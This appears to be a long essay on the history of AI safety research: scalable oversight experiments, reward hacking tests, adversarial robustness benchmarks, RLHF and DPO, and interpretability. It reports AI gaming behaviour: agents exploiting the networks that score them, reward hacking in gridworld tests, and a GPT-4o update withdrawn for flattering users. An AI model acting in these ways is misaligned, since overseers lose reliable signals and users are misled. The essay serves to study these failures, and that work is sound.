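Some of this work was new because it responded to recent systems. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 had learned arithmetic, though nobody had set out to teach them, so Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tests that would find such abilities before a model was released.

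The paper's main text discusses crashes, cyberattacks and nuclear close calls, but not human extinction. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that this was deliberate. He and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because research only about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics, and they kept existential risk implicit so that readers wouldn't dismiss the paper. He wanted over a third of the machine-learning community to work on safety, and thought interesting problems and prestige would persuade more people than philosophical arguments. By 2026, safety's share of papers at the three big conferences was about a quarter of that target, though the share of papers may not match the share of researchers.

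The reading test by Gates and Burns somewhat supports his view of the audience. He also argues that researchers who won't deal with existing risks are unlikely to deal with unfamiliar ones, and that making many small improvements takes far more people than the few who worry about extinction.

But researchers who don't know why a problem is on the list may choose the parts that matter least to the people who wrote it. In a 2022 post for readers who already cared about existential risk, Hendrycks and Woodside covered many of the same areas and added others, including "power-averseness", or getting systems to avoid gaining more power than they need. They gave it their highest rating for importance and said only a handful of people were working on it. *Unsolved Problems* mentions power-seeking only briefly, among other unintended goals, so an academic who read only the paper would hardly have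 guessed how much the problem mattered to Hendrycks.

This was a choice about presentation, and he published his reasons openly in the Alignment Newsletter. But few of the academics he hoped to reach were likely to read it.

### Whether translation changes the problem

A more general objection is that restating alignment as machine-learning tasks turns it into something people already work on. Safety Gym is an example, since engineers were trying to keep robots away from obstacles long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Another is adversarial robustness, which Hendrycks and colleagues included in their list of problems but rated the least neglected, among the ten most researched topics at the leading conferences.

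They reply that adversarial robustness, a familiar problem in machine learning, is part of alignment. Suppose a neural network scores an agent's performance, and the agent tries to get the highest possible score. The agent then has a reason to find inputs that the network scores too highly, just as an attacker looks for a picture that an image classifier mislabels. The network therefore has to be adversarially robust to score the agent reliably.

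This is a good reason to keep robustness on the list, but it doesn't show that the robustness research already under way would help. Most of it concerned tiny changes to images, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned against concentrating too much on such changes. The objection is strongest when restating a problem as a machine-learning task removes what made it hard, as Safety Gym did by telling the agent what was unsafe.

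*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticises the 2016 list on different grounds. It matches three of the five problems with real cases to look for what the technical descriptions miss. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong, which is convenient for machine-learning researchers but draws attention away from the people and organisations that use the system.

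### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors

Scalable oversight didn't suit gridworlds, but language models made it possible to test. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the results at the end. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The non-experts are in roughly the position of people supervising a superhuman system, except that experts can still find their mistakes.

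Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first, simplified version at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test. The QuALITY stories were about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read a whole story. They could question a chatbot freely. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of the experts.

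| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result, although they often had less relevant knowledge than the model. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, and to restart the conversation to check whether it gave the same answer. With 100 questions per person in each condition, the combined score has a standard error of up to about four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

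Bowman and colleagues did not think the method was good enough for more capable systems. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible for questions that no human can answer. They also dropped one of the five participants from each of the two tasks, because these people did so well alone (84 and 89 per cent) that they hardly counted as non-experts. That fits the design, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help. Most worryingly, when the group's vote on MMLU was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right only 81 per cent of the time, and participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

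Other researchers have since used the design. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions its use for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model takes the place of the non-experts and a larger one learns from its imperfect labels. But a task suits the design only until models overtake the experts at it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to judge the tasks for which they need scalable oversight. A method that works when experts can check the results may therefore fail on tasks beyond their ability, and the failure would be hard to detect.

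### Which problems still have active tests

Interest in reward hacking has revived because engineers now find it in the language models they train. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the aim or the rewards. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini looped between two cells, much like the agents of 2017, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps.

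This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks. GPT-5-mini's loop earned it less visible reward (9.4) than Qwen3 got for doing laps (24.1), so it was not giving up the designers' aim to get a higher score. In the world with the absent supervisor, all four models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the long way round when the supervisor was present. These models seem to have at least partly misunderstood the game. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the reward. This widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores, which is closer to what Leike and colleagues had in mind.

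The same experiments cover distributional shift. When the lava moved, even the best of the four models averaged −6.5 out of a possible 40 or so. All four nearly solved the island world, which Leike and colleagues had built to test safe exploration, meaning whether an agent stays out of the water while it is still learning. But a language model that already knows about islands can pass that test without learning anything.

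Safe exploration has more demanding tests, starting with Safety Gym. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, and *SafeDreamer* (2023) used five of its tasks to test a new method. *CRAX* (2026) is a newer benchmark designed to run quickly. Side effects are still tested with the box-and-corner gridworld, which *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* used along with four other gridworlds in April 2026. That paper also adapted the dangers to office tasks, such as moving a database or reviewing documents for compliance, which are much closer to what people now ask agents to do.

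## Adversarial robustness, an early safety problem with a standard score

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. It drew far more researchers than side effects or safe exploration did. Research on it began with a finding about the network that had won ImageNet in 2012. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made tiny changes to photographs that the network had classified correctly, choosing the changes to make it err. People could hardly see the difference, but in one set of examples the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

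Szegedy and colleagues found a change like this for every image they tried. The networks were much less sensitive to random noise. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but it got none right after far smaller changes chosen to cause errors. Digits altered to mislead one network also caused errors in others, at rates between 2 and 87 per cent depending on the pair of networks.

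### How the score works

Szegedy and colleagues measured how small a change could fool a network. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) instead fixed the size of the change and measured how often the network erred. Most later papers did the same.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model gets right whatever permitted change an attacker makes. If *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model, the image counts as correct only if

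*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every change *δ* that moves no colour value by more than *ε*.

For CIFAR-10's small images, researchers usually set *ε* at 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range.

The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how far a network's ordinary accuracy can differ from its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly when they are altered to fool it. In late 2020 it listed an ordinary network that classified 94.78 per cent of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0.00 per cent. A network from Aleksander Madry and colleagues scored 87.14 per cent on unaltered images and 44.04 per cent on the robust measure. Madry's team had used adversarial training, which alters the training images to fool the network and trains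 it to classify them correctly.

Nobody can calculate robust accuracy exactly for a large network. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 settings, the number of permitted versions has more than 3,700 digits. Researchers instead run a program that searches for a harmful change to each image, and count the images for which it finds none. If the search misses a harmful change, the image wrongly counts as safe, so the measured score is either correct or too high. This gives researchers an awkward incentive when they test their own defences, because a less thorough search makes a defence look better.

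### Why so many researchers joined

Some of Gates's interviewees had asked for examples of failure in current systems. An adversarial example was such a failure, and it could be shown on one slide. Researchers didn't have to believe anything about future AI to find it interesting. Most of the work concerned images, so vision researchers could take it up without leaving their subfield.

Work on adversarial robustness was also easy to start, because the datasets were public and Goodfellow and colleagues had described a "simple and fast" way to generate adversarial examples. Researchers could compare a new defence with earlier ones in a table of ordinary and robust accuracy. Those without a new defence could publish a paper by breaking someone else's. There were also contests at NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018.

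Some researchers took up the problem out of scientific interest. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks were vulnerable because they behave largely linearly, so many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect. Theorists still study the weakness, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The literature grew quickly. In 2018 Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty recent defence papers that followed much the same rules. The paper describing the RobustBench leaderboard put the whole literature on adversarial examples at more than 2,000 papers in late 2020, and at more than 3,000 in a 2021 version. These are round numbers, and the 2018 figure covers only defences, so they give at best a rough idea of the growth. The count of safety papers at the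 three big conferences probably left out most robustness work, though robustness was still the largest safety topic in that count from 2020 to 2022.

Gilmer and colleagues criticized this literature, but they agreed that clear rules had made follow-up research easier. It is hard to say how much of the growth the score explains, because the demonstration came just as deep learning was taking over computer vision, and the score followed a year later. Many papers also presented the problem as one of computer security, a field that already had researchers and customers.

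### Defences that failed a second test

The score attracted many defences, and most of the ones that other researchers checked closely turned out to be much weaker than claimed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR that year. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows everything about the model except the outcome of its random choices. The new attacks broke six of the defences completely and one partly, under the limits that the original papers had set.

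| Method | Robust accuracy in the original paper | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (strongest version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The papers used different datasets and limits, so the rows aren't comparable with each other. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a series of on–off steps, made an adversarially trained network easier to fool. The network kept 30 per cent accuracy with the encoding and 47 per cent without it.

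The original tests were too weak because they relied on the network's gradient, which indicates which small changes to an input will increase the network's error. The seven broken defences removed or scrambled the gradient, sometimes unintentionally, so the tests found few errors even though harmful changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues found those changes by adapting their tests to each defence.

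Reviewers accepted the thermometer paper despite a warning sign that careful readers could have spotted. The paper reported 80 per cent accuracy against an attacker who knew everything about the model, but only 67 per cent against one without access to it. The fully informed attacker can do anything the less informed one can, so it should never do worse.

The failure rate of seven out of nine applies only to a selected group of ICLR papers. Athalye and colleagues left out two that offered mathematical guarantees and one that claimed protection only against attackers without access to the model. One of the seven was meant as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, rather than as a defence. But other re-tests had similar results. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences, across this study and two earlier ones, that were less robust than first reported. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*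 (2019) states that other researchers quickly found that most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. Both of the ICLR methods that held up used adversarial training.

### RobustBench

By 2020 a newcomer could not easily tell which published scores to trust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up the *RobustBench* leaderboard to deal with this. They run the same four attacks on every model themselves, and count an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under each attack. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then reports the lower score.

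RobustBench also excludes three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard tests without being more robust, such as models with random outputs. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard against some useful ideas, but they preferred a reliable score to an open competition. The CIFAR-10 test images are public, so RobustBench can't rely on hidden data. It protects the score mainly by testing models harder than most of their creators did.

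The need remained in late 2020, when the leaderboard included a defence from ICLR 2020 with a robust accuracy of 0.26 per cent and one from a leading 2019 vision conference with 0.28 per cent. But the best scores were rising. The table gives the leading CIFAR-10 entry at each date. The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyses the 186 defended models on the leaderboard.

| Date of entry | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
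|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

A gain of 31 points in six years is substantial, and it is more believable than the claims of 2018 because every model faced the same attacks. Some of the gain came from more training data. The leading entry of October 2020 used extra images, and an entry from the same month with the same network design but without them scored only 57.14 per cent.

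The best model still fails on a quarter of the pictures. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 44.78 per cent. On ImageNet, where the permitted change is half as large, it is 62.12 per cent. When Bunzel published these figures in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024. Researchers may have run out of ideas, or moved to other problems and stopped submitting.

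Bunzel also points out that defences make networks less accurate on unaltered images, which the usual tables don't show. Researchers tend to compare a new defence with earlier ones and seldom mention how well an undefended network would do. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on those from ImageNet. About half of the comparisons across all the datasets use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. A company would want to know how much accuracy it would lose before using a defended model, since most of its users aren't attackers.

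### Whether the score matched real threats

Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic objection, which would apply even if every test were perfect. They looked for a real product that someone would want to attack but could attack only by making invisible changes to its input, and they couldn't find a convincing example.

The standard score does not cover attackers who make large or obvious changes, as many real attackers can. Many defence papers mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash, but that person could also knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and malware writers can change as much of a program as they like, provided it still works. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture visibly, because their viewers will put up with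 it. The score is also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change.

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. The undefended network in the earlier example errs on about 5 per cent of such images and Madry's defended network on about 13 per cent, so this attacker would succeed more than twice as often against Madry's.

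They also checked whether robustness to small changes carried over to larger ones. They tested the best defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules, and its accuracy fell to zero when they made obvious changes to the background but left the digit readable.

One reply is that the standard score was never meant to describe a real attack. Goodfellow, a co-author of both the 2014 paper and this critique, had intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped a solution would extend to harder problems. In the critique, he defends such work as basic research that may help security later. He also disagrees with his co-authors about the attacker who submits ordinary images. He thinks the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and reuse them.

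Goodfellow thinks the choice of model should depend on how often attackers are likely to appear. In one example, a defended model was less accurate on ordinary inputs, and was the better choice only if an attacker of the assumed kind was present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Few defence papers reported such a figure.

In a related reply, Croce and colleagues say that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that it can also help with other goals, such as making networks easier to interpret. This seems right, since a model that fails when a few colours shift slightly is hardly robust. But the toy-problem defence was more convincing in 2014 than in 2018. By then, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best methods mostly trained directly for the score, and their gains did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

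The objection also matters for alignment. An agent that exploits the network scoring its behaviour, the case that worried Hendrycks and his co-authors, has no reason to limit itself to tiny changes. It could look for any behaviour that the network scores too highly, which makes it more like the spammer than like an attacker bound by the standard rules.

### Language models

Researchers have since turned from image classifiers to language models, where attackers try to get a chatbot to give harmful answers or an AI agent to follow a stranger's instructions. This threat is much easier to believe in. But *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the new problems are less clearly defined than the old ones and harder to solve and evaluate, and that even the toy problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved. Nicholas Carlini, who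 had helped break the ICLR defences, is a co-author.

In the image problem, each image had a correct label and the attacker's changes had a numerical limit. A person attacking a chatbot can write almost anything, over several messages if necessary, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Researchers can count how many known attacks succeed, but a defence that blocks all of them may fail against a new one, especially if the attacker knows how the defence works. Relying on that count would repeat the mistake of 2018, this time without an agreed limit on the attacker to make the test fair.

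Rando and colleagues present an argument rather than a measurement, and their title is probably too bleak, since a defence can make attacks slower or more expensive without stopping them all. But their worry about evaluation fits the history of the image work. Each ICLR defence paper had claimed a specific accuracy under a stated limit, so Athalye and colleagues could test the claims and show that the defences had failed. Claims about language models are vaguer, so researchers may take much longer to find out that a defence doesn't work.

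## Learning from human feedback, a safety method that became standard practice

Learning from human feedback means training a model on people's judgements of which of its outputs are better. Unlike adversarial robustness, which had a standard score early on but few convincing uses, it was useful in products before it had a benchmark of its own. The method began as safety research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for goals that nobody could write down as a reward, and they cited concerns from Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. Two of the six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had helped write *Concrete Problems*, and Jan Leike and Miljan Martic published the gridworlds later that year. Christiano had just finished a doctorate in learning theory, and he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment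 team (Filan, 2021).

### How choices become a reward

One of the tasks was to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People can easily recognise a good backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. The researchers watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

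The robot needed far more practice than anyone could watch, so the researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which clip a person would choose. The robot practised to get high scores from the reward model while people went on comparing new clips. If the reward model gives clip A a total reward of *r*(A) and clip B a total of *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

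P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 about 88 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, and a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

To fit the reward model, a program penalises it by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a 73 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. When the person chose B, the program adjusts the network to raise B's reward relative to A's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This caps every prediction at 95 per cent, so one careless answer can't distort the model much.

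They also tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games whose scores they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat a standard method trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, so the individual scores are uncertain.

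The method therefore had public test environments and a hidden true score from the start. It was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an Atari experiment at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. Two years later, however, the three big conferences still had hardly any safety papers. The count may have missed some work on preferences, but it suggests that a score and a low price were not enough to attract many researchers quickly.

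### From backflips to summaries

The next important test was on summarisation, a task people already wanted machines to do. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries and used them to fit a reward model. They then measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written.

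A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) won 61 per cent of these comparisons after training on human feedback. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43 per cent. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the difference. Adjusting for length lowered their score by about five points. The comparison was also unequal because the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of paid labelling, and the team could not afford to collect as many good written summaries for the imitating models.

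Summarisation already had an automatic score, ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from models trained to imitate human-written ones, ROUGE matched their raters' preferences about 57 per cent of the time. For summaries from models trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. ROUGE had stopped being useful as the models improved, and a learned reward model matched the raters' preferences more often.

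But a model can also learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model they had started with. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the reward in training was

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)],

where *π* is the probability that the model now gives the answer, *π*₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the summaries at first improved. With further optimisation they got worse, until the reward model tended to prefer the summaries that people disliked. Hendrycks and his co-authors had worried about this sort of failure.

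### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next piece of text on a web page, not to do what a user asks. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story ideas, while InstructGPT, the version trained with human feedback, wrote the story.

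The team hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, so this was an efficient way to collect comparisons.
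3. The model practised on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers and a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. The last stage of training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a million billion operations per second). Training GPT-3 took about 60 times as much computing, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

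Learning from human feedback was very good value for a company selling a language model, whatever its views on superintelligence. The safety gains were less consistent. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but more toxic when instructed to be toxic, and it was no less biased.

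*Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude as systems that used the method, which by then most people called RLHF. Nearly every large chat model since has used some form of learning from preferences.

### A version for smaller budgets

Few university groups could repeat this work. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Training was also often unstable and required running several large networks at once.

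A group at Stanford found a way to leave out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised reward and asked which model would maximise it exactly. The best model takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by e^(*r*/*β*), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Turning this round gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

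*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then the logistic function of

*β* ln[*π*(A) / *π*₀(A)] − *β* ln[*π*(B) / *π*₀(B)].

Suppose *β* is 1, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. The difference between the logarithms of these two changes is 2 ln 2, or 1.39, which gives a predicted 80 per cent chance that a person prefers A. With *β* at 0.1 the same changes would give only 53 per cent, so the model would have to move much further from its starting point to fit the same choice. A student can use this formula to train the language model directly on people's choices, much as they would train an image classifier on labels.

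Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to six billion parameters, including open ones such as GPT-J. They didn't need to pay for new training comparisons because Stiennon's team had published its Reddit data and Anthropic had released 170,000 labelled dialogues. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new method's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the reinforcement-learning version.

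The evidence on dialogue was more limited. The team tried a public model trained with reinforcement learning but couldn't get it to do better than the model without that training. As a substitute, they generated 128 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did about as well, with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

Other researchers soon published variants of DPO. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two of them. Identity policy optimisation, from 2023, does not assume the logistic formula, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, from 2024, needs only a label marking a single answer as desirable or not. By 2025 the literature was large enough for a survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presented DPO as an alternative to training a reward model. The count of papers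 at the three big conferences includes 457 on alignment training between 2019 and 2026, more than on adversarial robustness.

### The benchmarks came later

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, appeared in March 2024, ten months after DPO. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the score is the share of items for which a reward model gives the better answer the higher reward. RewardBench 2 followed in 2025. In most of its items, the reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

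DPO and both of the variants above came before RewardBench, so RewardBench can't have started the rush. But researchers had some of what a benchmark provides, because they had public comparisons to train on and could report how often a judge preferred one model's answers to another's. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of anonymous chatbots, opened the same month DPO appeared.

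This history fits a weaker version of the claim that measurable progress attracts researchers. Researchers needed some accepted way to compare methods, and a win rate was good enough. But win rates had been available since 2020, and most researchers arrived after chatbots had become popular and the method had become cheap. Because these changes happened at about the same time, we can't tell from the dates how much each one mattered.

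### Whether it counts as a success for alignment

The frog story is a small success if alignment means getting a system to do what its users intend. Ouyang and colleagues argued that alignment research had been rather abstract, and that working with real customers showed researchers what worked and what didn't. They admitted that this approach doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

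Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, still defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF, but he rejected the idea that any progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling RLHF a "basic solution", meant to let people get on with harder problems. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers.

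Others thought the method had mainly made AI more capable and sped up its deployment. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that human feedback was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

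Christiano replied that training on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He also pointed out that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of the critic's estimate of world investment in AI that year, which was $200–500 billion. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT would make general AI arrive one to four weeks sooner. The critic answered that the $10 billion was aimed more directly at general AI than most of that investment, and so might count three to five times as much.

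Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the estimates in weeks mostly show how much the two disagreed. Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field might matter more than the dates.

Ouyang and colleagues provide better evidence on whether imitation would have worked nearly as well. They report that raters preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on written answers about 73 per cent of the time. The advantage is clear, though InstructGPT had also learned from many more human judgements. The figure may be too high, since raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 prompted with examples slightly less often, 71 per cent of the time, and the paper's other results suggest that GPT-3 was weaker than the version trained on written answers.

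Christiano thought the gap was modest, and pointed to two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second used reinforcement learning. But other commenters noted that the first had also used human feedback, because it had learned from outputs that people had rated highly. The comparison is some evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, but little evidence about what would have happened without human ratings.

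On this evidence, the critic seems right that human feedback made the product considerably better and probably brought it to market sooner. But whether the work was a mistake depends on whether the harder research it was meant to support gets done in time.

The case also shows a weakness in Hendrycks and Woodside's proposed test, which is that safety should improve without a matching rise in general ability. InstructGPT would pass if ability were measured by several standard language tests, because its scores on them fell slightly. But it was far more useful to customers, and usefulness attracts investment. Whether a company is safetywashing when it advertises such a model as safer therefore depends partly on how one measures ability.

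### What the method leaves unsolved

The method trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so it works only as well as those people can judge. Stiennon and colleagues said that anyone can catch a bad summary by reading the original, but that the mistakes of more capable systems would be harder to spot. A rater who can't tell a sound argument from a persuasive one will reward both. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* therefore calls it "completely wrong" to conclude from RLHF that alignment is tractable. The title goes too far, but a model's good behaviour on questions that people can check is weak evidence of how it will behave on questions they can't.

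OpenAI ran into this difficulty publicly in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users had presumably enjoyed many of the flattering answers.

Kirgis (2025), in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment*, points out that companies use RLHF both to keep models safe and to fit them to users' preferences in tasks such as planning and research. These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that the models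 usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

Raters also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to this group and to their own instructions, not to human values in general. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) goes further and disputes that ranking answers as helpful, harmless and honest is a suitable route to safe or ethical AI.

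The results can also depend on which comparisons a model learns from. In a study described in a summary from Harvard, RLHF improved models' performance on tests of ethics by 31 per cent on average, but reduced truthfulness by 25 per cent and increased stereotypical bias by 150 per cent. InstructGPT, by contrast, had become more truthful, perhaps because its contractors had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases. A reward model trained on less careful judgements can predict them fairly accurately and still teach a model to say false things that people like.

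## Interpretability, which grew before it had agreed measures

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. It had no standard score like the one for adversarial robustness, and companies didn't need it to sell chatbots, whereas they did need human feedback. Yet it is the largest area of safety research in the count of papers at the three big conferences, with 657, and it overtook adversarial robustness in 2023. The first broad benchmarks for comparing its methods appeared in 2025.

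Interpretability is the hardest case for the claim that measurable progress attracts researchers, though the timing is less clear than it looks. The same count includes only 215 safety papers of any kind up to the end of 2023, so at least two thirds of the interpretability papers came later, and some of their authors had benchmarks to use.

Still, the field was well established by the start of 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published that January, had co-authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in September 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to trace how a network computes its answers, had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

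### What drew people in

Interpretability research took few resources to start. GPT-2 Small, one of the most studied models, has 117 million parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. Anyone can download it, pause it at any step, and read or change any number inside it.

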